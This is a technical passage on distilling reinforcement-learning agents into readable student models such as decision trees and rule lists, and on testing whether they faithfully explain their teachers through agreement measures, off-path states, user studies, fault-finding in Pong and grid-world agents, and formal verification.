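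Similarly, penalties on connections between distant units, like the one Soligo and colleagues used to form modules, can create modules in a student whose teacher has none. These modules are useful for understanding or repairing a student that replaces the teacher. But to learn how the teacher computes its actions, researchers have to examine the teacher's own network, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent.

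### Varied levels and clearer features

Changing the training levels may also make a network's internal features clearer. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) studied agents for CoinRun, a platform game with an unlimited supply of generated levels. An agent trained on many levels had features that responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws. The paper proposed the diversity hypothesis, that interpretable features tend to arise if and only if the training environments are varied enough. An agent can memorise a few levels, but it has to recognise the objects when it trains on many.

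To test this, they trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features from each agent on whether the feature responded consistently to the same objects and whether its effect on the predicted reward made sense. The table gives averages over the two agents and, for the ratings, the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
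|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall trend is strong, but the ratings are noisy. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

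They have better evidence that some of the features do what they appear to do. They edited the weights of a well-trained agent to remove the effect of its buzzsaw feature. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37% of levels to 12.76%, while other failures barely changed. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it hit them in 32.2% of levels. So the feature matters, but the agent must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

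Adding just any kind of variety isn't enough. Hilton and colleagues also varied the appearance of the objects and added noise to the images, but a method that generates pictures of what each unit responds to still produced only clouds of colour. An earlier paper, *Network Randomization* (2019), reports that randomising the images helped CoinRun agents in unfamiliar levels and made their internal features less sensitive to appearance, but it didn't test whether people could interpret those features. No later study seems to have repeated the ratings on other games.

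Varied levels help to separate two explanations only if the explanations predict different behavior in some of those levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right. Even if an agent has a clear coin feature, its behavior on 100,000 such levels can't show whether it has learned to reach the coin or just to run to the right.

Retraining an agent on more levels also produces a new policy. If the original agent cannot be replaced, one could record its actions in many new levels and train a student on them. But if the original memorised a few levels, it will act badly in the new ones, and a student with clear object features would poorly explain an agent that may be choosing its actions by counting steps.

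### Testing whether a cleaner explanation is true

When training rewards a certain kind of explanation, the student may learn to produce it without the explanation being true. Suppose the probability that a driving student brakes depends on how visible a sign is (x, from 0 to 1):

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-50(x-0.5)}}$$

At x = 0.9, the gradient is about 0.0000001, so the sign would appear dark on a gradient map. But removing the sign lowers the probability of braking from almost 1 to almost 0. A student can therefore keep DIGR's penalty low by making its response flat around the training frames, while still depending on an input that the map marks as irrelevant.

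The explanation may also fit the student but not the teacher. Xing and colleagues found that DIGR students withstood four kinds of adversarial attack, small input changes designed to mislead a network, much better than their teachers. Students trained by distillation alone were only slightly better than the teachers. This robustness is useful if the student will replace the teacher, but it shows that the penalty changed how the network responds to its inputs. An investigator who used the student to find out why an attack had fooled the teacher could be misled, because the same attack might not fool the student.

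The risk would be greater if people supplied the target maps. Xing and colleagues suggest that DIGR could use maps drawn by experts in place of the teacher's perturbation maps. The student would then learn to highlight what experts expect an agent to look at, even if the teacher looks at something else.

Four tests can reveal these problems:

1. **Train a second student without the penalty.** Keep the architecture, the training states and the distillation loss the same. If the penalised student agrees less often with the teacher, the penalty has changed the policy. Xing and colleagues made this comparison for attacks but not for their map scores, so some of the improvement in the maps might come from distillation alone.

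2. **Check the explanation with a method the training didn't target.** For a DIGR student, compute its own perturbation maps, which Xing and colleagues don't show, or move objects in the simulator. If the student's action changes when an unmarked object moves, the map is wrong.

3. **Repeat the change on the teacher.** Samadi and colleagues do this for every counterfactual. For a saliency map, remove an object that the student's map marks and see whether the teacher's action changes too.

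4. **Use a teacher whose reasons are known.** For example, train a teacher in rooms where a yellow object always lies beside the green one, then move the objects apart and keep a teacher that follows the yellow one. A good method should produce a student whose map marks the yellow object. If the map marks the green one, the method is showing what a sensible agent would look at.

If the student will replace the teacher, the third test is unnecessary, and a policy change found by the first test may even be welcome. The second test still matters, because a misleading map is just as dangerous when the student is the agent in charge.

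## Checking that the student explains the teacher

A student can have clean saliency maps or a tidy set of rules and still be a poor description of its teacher. The five checks below compare the two, ordered from the least strict test of the explanation to the strictest.

| Check | What to compare | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Total reward when each acts alone | The actions that earned it |
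| Action agreement | Actions in states the teacher visits | Actions everywhere else |
| Agreement off the usual path | Actions in possible states the teacher seldom or never visits | The inputs behind the actions |
| Attribution agreement | How each one's action responds when a single input changes | The computation between input and action |
| Shared mechanism | What happens when someone alters matching internal parts | Any parts nobody altered |

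A replacement has to pass only the return check, while a surrogate has to pass the three checks in the middle of the table. The mechanism check matters only for describing how the network computes its actions. A student can pass a stricter check and still fail an easier one, so a student with high agreement still needs its return tested before it acts.

### From agreement to return

If agreement were high enough, it could guarantee a good return without a separate test. Garrido-Merchán's bound shows how high it would have to be. The proof starts from an exact formula for the difference in return:

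$$R_T - R_S = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_T(s)\,A_S(s, a_T(s))$$

Here d_T(s) is the share of the teacher's visits that go to state s, with later visits discounted, and a_T(s) is the teacher's top action. A_S is that action's advantage if the student makes all later decisions. Where the two agree, the advantage is zero, because the formula compares the student's action with itself. Elsewhere it is at most 2R_max/(1−γ), where R_max is the largest possible reward. The visits to states where they disagree add up to the disagreement rate ε, so

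$$R_T - R_S \le \frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ is 0.99. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, and the bound is 20,000ε.

| Agreement | Largest loss the bound allows |
|---|---|
| 99% | 200 |
| 99.9% | 20 |
| 99.95% | 10 |
| 99.99% | 2 |

As noted earlier, 99% agreement with the teacher doesn't guarantee anything about the student's performance. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 requires 99.95% agreement, or at most one disagreement in 2,000 visited states. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 independently sampled states with no disagreements, and states from the same episode aren't independent.

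The bound was far too loose on the small key-and-door puzzle. Students of well-trained teachers disagreed with them in about 5% of visits. The bound allowed a loss of 994, but the students actually did better than their teachers by 0.073. Using the actual advantages instead of the worst case also gave a difference of 0.073, because the teacher's action was never the better one where they disagreed. With teachers that had stopped training early, disagreement rose to 29%. This tighter calculation then gave 0.739, while the true difference was 0.366, because some disagreements helped the student and others hurt it.

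The proof also assumes that the teacher always takes its top action. A teacher that samples from its probabilities can do better or worse than one that always takes its top action. After Garrido-Merchán edited the rules to raise their return, students of the undertrained teachers beat those teachers by 0.10 when the teachers sampled their actions and by 0.57 when they always took their top action. Anyone comparing returns therefore has to specify how the teacher chose its actions.

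A student can also agree closely with its teacher but miss what makes the teacher good. In the regression tasks of *Faithful to What?* (2025), some linear surrogates matched a network's outputs closely but predicted the real data worse than the network did. Some predicted worse than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

### Agreement and the commonest action

High agreement means little when the teacher nearly always takes the same action. Suppose a driving agent keeps its speed in 90% of states, brakes in 5% and accelerates in 5%. A student that always keeps its speed agrees with it in 90% of states.

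Weather forecasters deal with this problem by scoring a forecast against a simple reference, and Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, does the same for surrogates. Burger compares probabilities by their squared difference. Applied to matching actions, the score is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{1-\text{agreement}}{1-\text{share of the commonest action}}$$

A perfect copy has a skill of 1, and a student that always takes the teacher's most common action has a skill of 0. For the driving agent, 92% agreement corresponds to a skill of only 0.2.

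Another option is balanced accuracy, which measures agreement separately for each of the teacher's actions and averages the results, so braking counts as much as keeping speed. The student that never brakes or accelerates scores 100% on keeping speed and 0% on each of the other two actions, for an average of 33%.

The student's score needs a further adjustment when the teacher samples its actions, because a student that outputs one action can't predict a random draw. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026), which distils an agent built on a language model, divides the student's balanced accuracy by that of a second sample from the teacher. If a teacher pushes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4 in every state, a student that always pushes left matches more of the recorded actions than a second sample does. But both have a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the ratio is 1. The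 comparison is fair only if the student and the resampled teacher have the same information.

### The power-grid tree

Dmitruka and Freivalds's power-grid study shows why a surrogate needs more than one check. Their simulated grid allows 219 switching actions. After training the network for 200,000 steps, they collected only states in which at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. They sampled three of the network's actions in each state, then fitted the tree and the random forest to these samples.

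| Result | Doing nothing | Network | Tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1,821 | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Full three weeks survived, out of 100 episodes | 3 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Matches the network's top action | | | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Picks one of the network's top three actions | | | 99.9% | 93.8% |

The forest earned almost the same return as the tree but matched the network's top action far less often, so return doesn't show which student is closer to the network.

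Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how often a student that always chose the most common action would match the network, but we can estimate this roughly from their figures. A single leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses the same switch at one substation. The other leaves cover 10.4%, so even if they always matched the network, the large leaf must account for at least 67.9 percentage points of the tree's 78.3% agreement. If the test states are spread over the leaves in the same way, always choosing that switch would match the network in at least 68% of states. The tree's skill is then at most 0.32, and the forest does worse than a student that never changes its action. The 99.9% figure is also less impressive than it looks, because two actions make up most of the network's choices.

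The tree also relied mainly on busbar connections, while the network relied on line loads. The forest relied on the connections too, and Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that trees naturally exploit on-off variables like these.

The choice of training states may have added to the difference. Every state already had a heavily loaded line, so a condition such as "a line is close to its limit" was always true and couldn't help a tree choose between actions. One could check by changing power demand in the simulator, which alters the line loads but not the connections. If the network changes its action and the tree doesn't, the tree is missing something the network uses.

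The tree is therefore still a doubtful surrogate, and even the case for using it as a replacement has two weaknesses. Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report how well the network does when it always takes its top action, so it is unclear how much of the tree's advantage comes from avoiding random choices. In one episode, the tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit, which the simulator allows but a grid operator might not.

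### States off the usual path

A student's agreement with its teacher in the states the teacher visits is weak evidence that they agree in other states. When Garrido-Merchán trained rule lists for Lunar Lander only on states from the teacher's play, finer thresholds raised their agreement with the teacher. But their returns stayed between −467 and −240, and almost none landed safely. Lists trained with DAgger reached a return of 155, compared with the teacher's 221.

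An average over many states can hide errors close to the point where the action changes. Burger chose 50 points at which a small network was almost undecided between two classes and fitted a simple model around each one. The simple models' average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the chosen points. For a policy, the states close to a change of action determine whether a threshold in the student is in the right place.

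Useful test states include those the student reaches on its own, those where the teacher is nearly undecided, and those where usually correlated inputs diverge. The states must also be possible. When Burger added random noise to census records, about 73% of the results broke physical limits, such as a ban on negative capital gains, and preserving the correlations between inputs didn't help. With a simulator, one can instead nudge the car, move the paddle or take a few random actions, and compare what the student and teacher do.

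Even perfect agreement in every state a policy can reach may not be enough. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks to copy the same expert taxi driver, who has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that works through every state a policy can reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically. They then gave five of these networks more jobs. The table gives each network's probability of completing all its jobs.

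| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| E | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

If A were the teacher and B its student, no test of their actions on the five-job task could tell them apart. Longer tasks presumably require the networks to handle counts of completed jobs that never came up in training. An engineer who plans to use a student to predict its teacher's behaviour under new conditions should therefore test both under those conditions.

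### Whether the two depend on the same inputs

A researcher can measure attribution agreement directly by changing one input at a time and comparing how each model's action responds. Most changes have no effect, so this measure also needs a sensible baseline. Suppose a Pong teacher follows the ball and its student follows the opponent's paddle. In each of 100 states, a researcher moves the ball alone and then the paddle alone. Moving the ball changes only the teacher's action and moving the paddle changes only the student's, each in 40 states. Neither model reacts in the other 120 trials, so the two respond alike in 60% of trials despite relying on different inputs. The figure to report is agreement in the 80 trials where at least one model reacts, which here is 0%.

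Rankings of the most important inputs are less reliable because they depend on the attribution method. Gross and colleagues ranked the taxi networks' inputs by gradient and found different rankings among networks with identical behaviour. The 21 rankings they print have the same five inputs at the top, in varying order, and the first is always the flag for a finished episode. That flag presumably never changes while the taxi is driving, but an input's gradient can be large even if the input never changes. Shapley values that average over visited states have the opposite problem. They would be identical for all 82 networks, because the networks take the same actions in all those states.

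*Surrogate Fidelity*, by Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta (2026), compares eleven language models more systematically, to find out when a model with public weights can explain one that people can reach only through a company's servers. The researchers asked each model 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages and measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's scores that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for.

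| Comparison (median over pairs of models) | Answers | Effect of removing a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Only questions whose answer is yes | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Only questions whose answer is no | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The models agreed on answers more than on the sentences behind them. When the researchers removed single words instead of sentences, agreement on the text behind the answers fell to 0.17. Much of the gap comes from the questions, as the lower rows of the table show. Two competent models both lean towards "yes" when the answer is yes, whatever their reasons, and this raises their agreement on answers. Among questions that both models answered correctly, the gap reversed, with agreement of about 0.2 on answers and more than 0.5 on sentences.

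The figures don't apply to policies, because nobody had trained these models to copy one another, whereas a student learns from its teacher's actions and may also read different inputs. But the right answer probably influences agreement between policies too. Two driving agents may both brake for an obstacle simply because braking is correct, so their agreement is weak evidence of shared reasons. Comparing action probabilities only among states where the teacher takes the same action can reduce this effect. There is less direct evidence from policies, but it also shows students with good scores relying on different inputs. Besides the power-grid tree, this evidence includes Acero and Li's students for the four-legged robot, which copied the same teachers closely but ranked different inputs first.

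Chlenski and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity. Attention patterns, which record how much weight a model gives to each part of the text, were very similar across the open models, with a median r² of 0.90, but one model's attention accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in how another responded to missing sentences. Similar internal activity is therefore poor evidence of a shared mechanism. Researchers have to alter the activity in both models and see whether their behaviour changes in the same way. Bush and colleagues ran this kind of test on a single agent, using the Sokoban routes. The comparison is possible if the student is a network. A decision tree has no parts that correspond to a network's layers, so it can describe what the network responds to but not how the network computes its response.

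### Rudin's objection and the replies

Rudin objects that a copy is wrong somewhere unless it is perfect, in which case the original is unnecessary. A reader who has only the copy can't tell where it is wrong. A copy may also use different inputs, as in the COMPAS case, so Rudin would call it a "summary of predictions" or a "trend" instead of an explanation. Engineers who use a copy also have two models to troubleshoot.

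Rudin adds that the opaque model is often unnecessary. A three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. That evidence comes from data with a modest number of meaningful features and is less convincing for control tasks. On Half Cheetah, ORCAID's rules performed much worse than the network, even though they were too long to read in full.

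One reply is that an approximation can still be useful. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, point out that people rely on experts' explanations of their own judgements, even though these often don't match how the experts reached them. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. In another, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they also saw saliency maps. But they acknowledge studies in which explanations didn't help or made decisions worse, and one in which people trusted empty explanations about as much as real ones. An approximate explanation can therefore be worth having, but this doesn't help an investigator who has to know whether the explanation is true of one particular decision.

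*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares approximate explanations to idealised models in science, which leave things out but still help people understand. It adds that an interpretable model is also an approximation of the world. On this view, an explanation has to state where it applies and make predictions that people can test. For example, someone presenting a surrogate could report that it matches the teacher in 97% of states above a certain speed and hasn't been tested below that speed. The analogy is weaker for a student that nobody has checked, because a physicist who ignores friction knows what the model leaves out, while someone reading a newly distilled tree doesn't.

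Even if we accept approximations, explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this is true even if the model predicts perfectly and the explanation describes it perfectly, because neither fact establishes that the model works the way the world does. If the power-grid tree did explain its network, operators would learn that the network uses busbar connections, but they would need separate evidence that these connections keep the grid stable.

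*No silver bullet* offers a different reply to Rudin, arguing that the supposedly interpretable models she prefers, including decision trees, need explanations too. Suppose a mountain-car tree first tests whether the car is left or right of the valley's centre. On the left it pushes right if velocity is above −0.01, and on the right if velocity is above 0.01. For a car on the left with a velocity of 0.03, the path through the tree includes position, but the tree would push right at that velocity on either side. A careful reader would have to look for the smallest set of facts that guarantees the action, which here is the velocity alone. The warning about reading single paths is fair, but it doesn't answer Rudin's point about surrogates, because the tree itself contains everything needed to find that smaller set.

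### Surrogates that match the original everywhere

Some surrogates avoid the objection by matching the original on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) describes born-again trees, which Vidal and Schiffer introduced in 2020. The method finds the smallest single tree with exactly the same outputs as a given random forest or set of boosted trees.

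This is possible because the original's thresholds divide the input space into boxes, and its output is constant within each box. The method uses dynamic programming, which solves small parts of a problem and combines the solutions, to find the smallest tree that gives the right output for every box. Ten thresholds per input produce 14,641 boxes for four inputs and more than 214 million for eight. Finding the smallest tree is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a tree matches a forest is also NP-hard, although comparing two single trees is easy. Vidal and Ferry note that requiring a match only on plausible inputs can make the search easier.

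If both models take the same inputs, a born-again tree responds to every change in them exactly as the original does, so it passes every check except the one on mechanism. The other half of Rudin's argument still applies, because people could use the tree instead of the original. But the tree is still useful as an explanation if the original remains in use or if someone has to explain its past decisions. The main obstacle is size, because the tree has to reproduce the original's behavior exactly and may be far too large to read.

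Few reinforcement learning teachers are tree ensembles, though Dispoto and colleagues' trading agent uses boosted trees. Garrido-Merchán proves that rules with single-input thresholds can match a neural network exactly only in special cases, such as when the set of states is finite or the network's decision boundaries already run parallel to the axes. Otherwise, halving the lowest achievable disagreement takes about twice as many threshold levels per input, and the number of boxes along the boundary grows much faster than the number of levels.

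An oblique tree could in principle match a ReLU network exactly, but it might need a leaf for each of the network's linear pieces, and even a small network can have thousands. For most neural-network teachers, a readable student will only approximate the teacher, and people have to find out where the two differ.

### A checklist

Before running these checks, set whole episodes aside for testing and decide whether the teacher samples its actions or always takes the top one.

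| Check | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The student's return is close to the teacher's | If it is much lower, don't let the student act. If it is much higher, the student must be acting differently somewhere, so find out where before using it as a surrogate. |
| Agreement is well above the share of the commonest action | The student hasn't learned when the teacher does something else. Train it on more of the exceptions, or try a larger student or another kind. |
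| Agreement holds for each action and in high-stakes states | The overall score hides errors. Limit the explanation to the situations where agreement is high, or train a second student for the rest. |
| Agreement holds in possible states off the usual path | The explanation covers only familiar situations. Add the new states to the training data and refit, or state the limits. |
| Both models react when one input changes | The student relies on different inputs. It may still replace the teacher, but don't use it to explain the teacher's reasons. |
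| Students fitted to other samples, or of another kind, use the same inputs | The data don't determine which input the teacher uses. Collect states in which the competing inputs move apart. |
| Altering matching internal parts changes both models' behaviour in the same way | Describe the student as an account of what the teacher does, and study the teacher's own network to learn how it does it. |

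## Testing the explanation with readers and using it to find faults

A student model can match its teacher in every comparison and still fail to explain it if people misread the student. Few researchers have tested readable policies on people, and most of their tests measure only whether people can follow the student. Student models have also helped people find faults in agents, though in the cases below those people were the researchers who had trained them.

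### What readers do in these studies

In the usual task, people look at a state and at the student, then predict which action the student would take. Researchers count the correct predictions and record how long people took to make them. Many also ask people to rate how useful the explanation is and how much they trust the agent.

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
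| Predicting the student's action | People can follow the student | Whether the teacher would do the same |
| Predicting the teacher's action | The student helps people anticipate the teacher | Whether they know the teacher's reasons |
| Time taken | Following the student is quick | Whether the answers are right |
| Rated usefulness | People like the explanation | Whether it helps them |
| Trust | People are willing to rely on the agent | Whether they should |

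Asking readers about the student's action makes sense if the student will replace the teacher. If the student is a surrogate, readers need to predict the teacher's action, and their errors about the student can add to the student's errors about the teacher. Suppose readers predict a tree's action correctly in 90% of states, and the tree agrees with its teacher in 80%. The readers' predictions of the teacher could then be right in 70% to 90% of states.

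Trust is harder to measure, because a rating of 4 out of 5 has no right answer. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100%, how likely the system was to classify a text correctly. Researchers can compare such an estimate with the system's real accuracy. The study tested classifiers, but its method would also work for policies. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) treats trust as a decision. Its 280 participants had to pick the better policy, and at the end they chose whether to let the agent act or to act themselves. Scoring the two choices separately lets researchers spot people who hand control to an agent they have misjudged.

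### One policy as a tree, a text and a program

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, tested how much the format of an explanation matters. They recruited 231 people online and showed them a car driving on a simulated three-lane highway. Each person received the car's policy in one of four formats:

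- a decision tree, drawn as a diagram
- a description of the tree in ordinary prose
- the same description in simpler language, with indentation
- a program of if-else statements

Everyone first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and predicted what the car would do next, choosing from five options and rating their confidence. They repeated these tasks with the explanation in front of them, then filled in a questionnaire.

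The researchers combined the answers into one score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first sum covers the predictions made with the explanation and the second those made without it. Suppose that without the explanation someone gets two answers right and two wrong, all with a confidence of 0.6, for a total of 0. With the explanation, they get three right at 0.8 and one wrong at 0.4, for a total of 2.0. The score is 2.0 − 0 = 2.0.

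| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right answers with the explanation, out of four | The tree led the simplified text by 1.3 and the ordinary text by 1.1 |
| Score | The tree led the simplified text by 2.5, and the program led it by 1.4 |
| Rated usefulness | The simplified text led both the tree and the program |
| Rated ease of use | The program came behind the other three |
| Intention to use | The simplified text led the program |

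These leads are regression estimates that adjust for people's backgrounds, not simple differences between group averages, but a lead of more than one question in four is still large. People predicted the car's actions best with the tree, but they rated the simplified text as more useful. Choosing a format by ratings alone would therefore have led to worse predictions.

The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computer science experience predicted better with the simplified text than with the tree or the program. Some found the program discouraging, and one described it as "functionally useless". Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

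The ratings also depended partly on how the opening video ended. The same policy drove the car in both versions, but the car reached the finish line in one and crashed in the other. People who saw it finish had a better attitude towards the explanation, but they didn't predict the car's actions any better.

All four formats described the same tree, which was the policy itself and not an imitation of a network. The experiment therefore compares ways of presenting a student and doesn't test whether a student explains a teacher. It also used trees of at most four levels, and the tree format's lead might disappear for a tree as large as the 199-node power-grid one. Because no participants repeated the predictions without an explanation, some of the improvement in the second round may be due to practice. Practice would affect every format alike, so it doesn't explain the tree format's lead.

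The results complicate comparisons between architectures. If the same rules are easier to use as a diagram than as code, a study that shows trees as diagrams and formulas as text will favour trees. Slack and colleagues' earlier experiment had this problem.

### Two studies of trees for Ms. Pac-Man

The two studies of SILVER and its successor ReShap tested students distilled from networks, but they reveal less about readers. Qian and Zhao recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, and Qian and colleagues later recruited 50 people. In both studies, participants used one decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man to work out the action in each of four states. The researchers recorded their answers and times, then asked for one overall trust rating from 1 ("I would not rely on this model's decisions at all") to 5.

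The inputs were unnamed features from the teacher's network. One of the four questions in the larger study gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. With the tree that Qian and Zhao print, a reader answers it like this:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? Yes, so go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? Yes, so the answer is action 7.

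The task measures whether people can compare numbers and follow branches. Someone who had never heard of Ms. Pac-Man could answer correctly without understanding why the agent moves as it does.

It is also unclear which tree the 50 participants used. The tree in Qian and colleagues' paper begins by testing whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but the questions don't give a value for feature 13. The features they give match Qian and Zhao's older tree, which was trained on only 36 states. The larger study therefore seems to have tested readers on a different student from the one whose performance the paper reports.

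Qian and colleagues chart the answers, times and trust ratings but don't report an accuracy rate or average time in the text. They conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. Qian and Zhao make the stronger claim that theirs substantially improves people's understanding. Neither study included a group that made predictions without the tree or with a different explanation, so neither can show an improvement. Both studies used only trees, so they also can't show whether people would have done better with a formula or a rule list.

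The trust ratings add little, because a person who has just followed four paths without difficulty may trust the tree for that reason alone. The exercise gave no evidence that the tree plays well or resembles the network. The ratings would be more informative if people gave them separately for states where the tree is right and states where it is wrong, since good readers should trust it less where it is wrong.

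To rank architectures, researchers would have to give readers students with different architectures, all trained on the same teacher, with the same named inputs and equally careful presentation. Readers would predict the teacher's action, including in states where the students choose different actions, and a control group would see only recordings of the teacher. Readers could also look for a fault the researchers had planted in the teacher, a task closer to what an engineer wants from an explanation.

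### The Pong agent that watched its opponent

The best-known fault found by reading a student is in Pong. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues found it with their SCoBots, the agents that play from named objects and relations.

When Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues read the decision tree for Pong, they saw that it used the height of the opponent's paddle where a person would expect it to use the ball. This works as long as the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the problem was not visible in the agent's high score.

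They confirmed the fault by hiding the opponent. The ball was still visible, so an agent that followed it should have played as well as before, but this agent's performance fell sharply. To repair the agent, they retrained it without the opponent's paddle in its inputs, which left the ball as the obvious thing to follow. The retrained agent could play with the opponent hidden.

The hidden-opponent test was essential because the inputs were so closely correlated that another tree for the same agent might have tested the ball instead. A reader of that tree would have seen a sensible strategy and stopped looking for faults.

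The student's form also affects how easy a fault is to notice. A strange test near the top of a tree stands out because it affects most decisions. In Grandien and colleagues' version of the agent, a set of rules chooses each action by majority vote. A rule about the opponent's paddle might decide many games or always be outvoted, and a reader would have to count votes over many states to find out.

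### The grid-world agent that ignored its goal

Marton and colleagues used SYMPOL, which trains a tree directly on reward, to find a different kind of fault. In their task, DistShift, an agent has to get past lava to reach a goal on a small grid. During training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

Each test in the tree checks whether a certain object is in a certain square near the agent. Marton and colleagues saw from the tree that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which made it follow the wall. It hadn't learned to look for the goal or to find a way around the lava, but following the wall happened to lead to the right corner.

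To check this reading, they moved the goal and the lava to random positions, and the agent got stuck. They then trained a new tree with positions that changed every episode. This tree contained tests for recognising the goal and walking into it, and it solved the randomised grids.

The return on the original task did not reveal this failure. SYMPOL's tree averaged 0.939 on that task, and an ordinary network averaged 0.951. Marton and colleagues report that uninterpretable policies failed in the same way when the layout changed.

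They argue that a distilled tree would have been less reliable for finding the fault, because it may have lost information about its network. The warning is fair in general but has little support on this task. The trees they distilled from the network scored 0.952 and 0.954, so the conversion did not reduce the return. Reading one of these trees might have exposed the same fault, if someone had then moved the goal and run the network itself. SYMPOL's advantage is that its tree is the agent, so a fault in the tree is always a fault in the agent.

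This was also an easy test of the reader, because Marton and colleagues knew what a correct policy had to contain and that DistShift's designers had built it to reveal this kind of failure. Someone without that knowledge might have considered wall-following a reasonable way through a maze. The important clue was a missing test for the goal, and people may overlook a missing test more easily than a strange one.

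### Choosing a repair

The repair depends on which policy will act afterwards. If the student will replace the network, developers can edit the student, as Kohler and colleagues did with their Pong program. If the network will keep acting, it needs different inputs, as in the Pong case, or more varied training, as in DistShift. After retraining, it also needs a new student to explain it.

Removing an input works only if the agent doesn't need it. A better Pong player might watch the opponent's paddle for a good reason, such as aiming the ball away from it. Varying the training conditions keeps the input available but breaks its misleading connection with the right action. This requires a simulator that lets someone vary the paddle's position independently of the ball's, or place the goal away from the corner.

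People who read the rules for faults can also miss weaknesses that aren't visible in them. Mirrored rules, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used to improve their teachers, are one way to search for such weaknesses automatically. A proof is more thorough because it covers every state in a region.

### Turning a tree into a formula

Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER mainly to produce trees that a computer could verify. Their clearest example is a toy version of Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the player moves a paddle along the bottom and loses if the paddle misses the ball. The state is five numbers: the ball's position (x, y), its velocity in each direction and the paddle's position.

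The aim is to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. A solver can't check infinitely many steps, so the proof uses one round trip of the ball. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to fall the whole way and return. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, the same holds for every later round trip, so the tree never loses.

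The proof works as follows:

1. **Divide the states into regions.** Each leaf of the tree covers a region with straight boundaries, and the tree takes the same action throughout it. The game's own rules divide the regions further, because a ball that hits a wall moves differently from one in mid-air.

2. **Write the next state for each region.** Suppose a leaf moves the paddle right by 1. While the ball is in mid-air, its next position is its old position plus its velocity, the velocity stays the same, and the paddle's position rises by 1. These are all linear formulas.

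3. **Link the steps.** If S_i is one of the k regions and s_t is the state at step t, the game must satisfy

$$\phi_t = \bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\big(s_{t-1}\in S_i \Rightarrow s_t = A_i s_{t-1} + b_i\big)$$

where A_i and b_i hold the numbers of that region's linear formula, ⋀ means that all the conditions hold, and ⇒ means "implies".

4. **State the claim.** Let ψ_t mean that the ball is in the upper half at step t. The claim is

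$$\Big(\psi_0 \wedge \bigwedge_{t=1}^{40}\phi_t\Big) \Rightarrow \bigvee_{t=1}^{40}\psi_t$$

where ⋁ means that at least one of the conditions holds.

5. **Look for an exception.** A solver searches for numbers that satisfy the left side but not the right. If none exist, the claim is proved. If it finds some, they describe a game that the tree loses.

Bastani and colleagues print ⋁ instead of ⋀ in the formula for step 3, which must be a slip. With ⋁, only one region's condition has to hold. Every state lies outside at least one region, and that region's condition then holds automatically, so the formula would allow the ball to jump anywhere.

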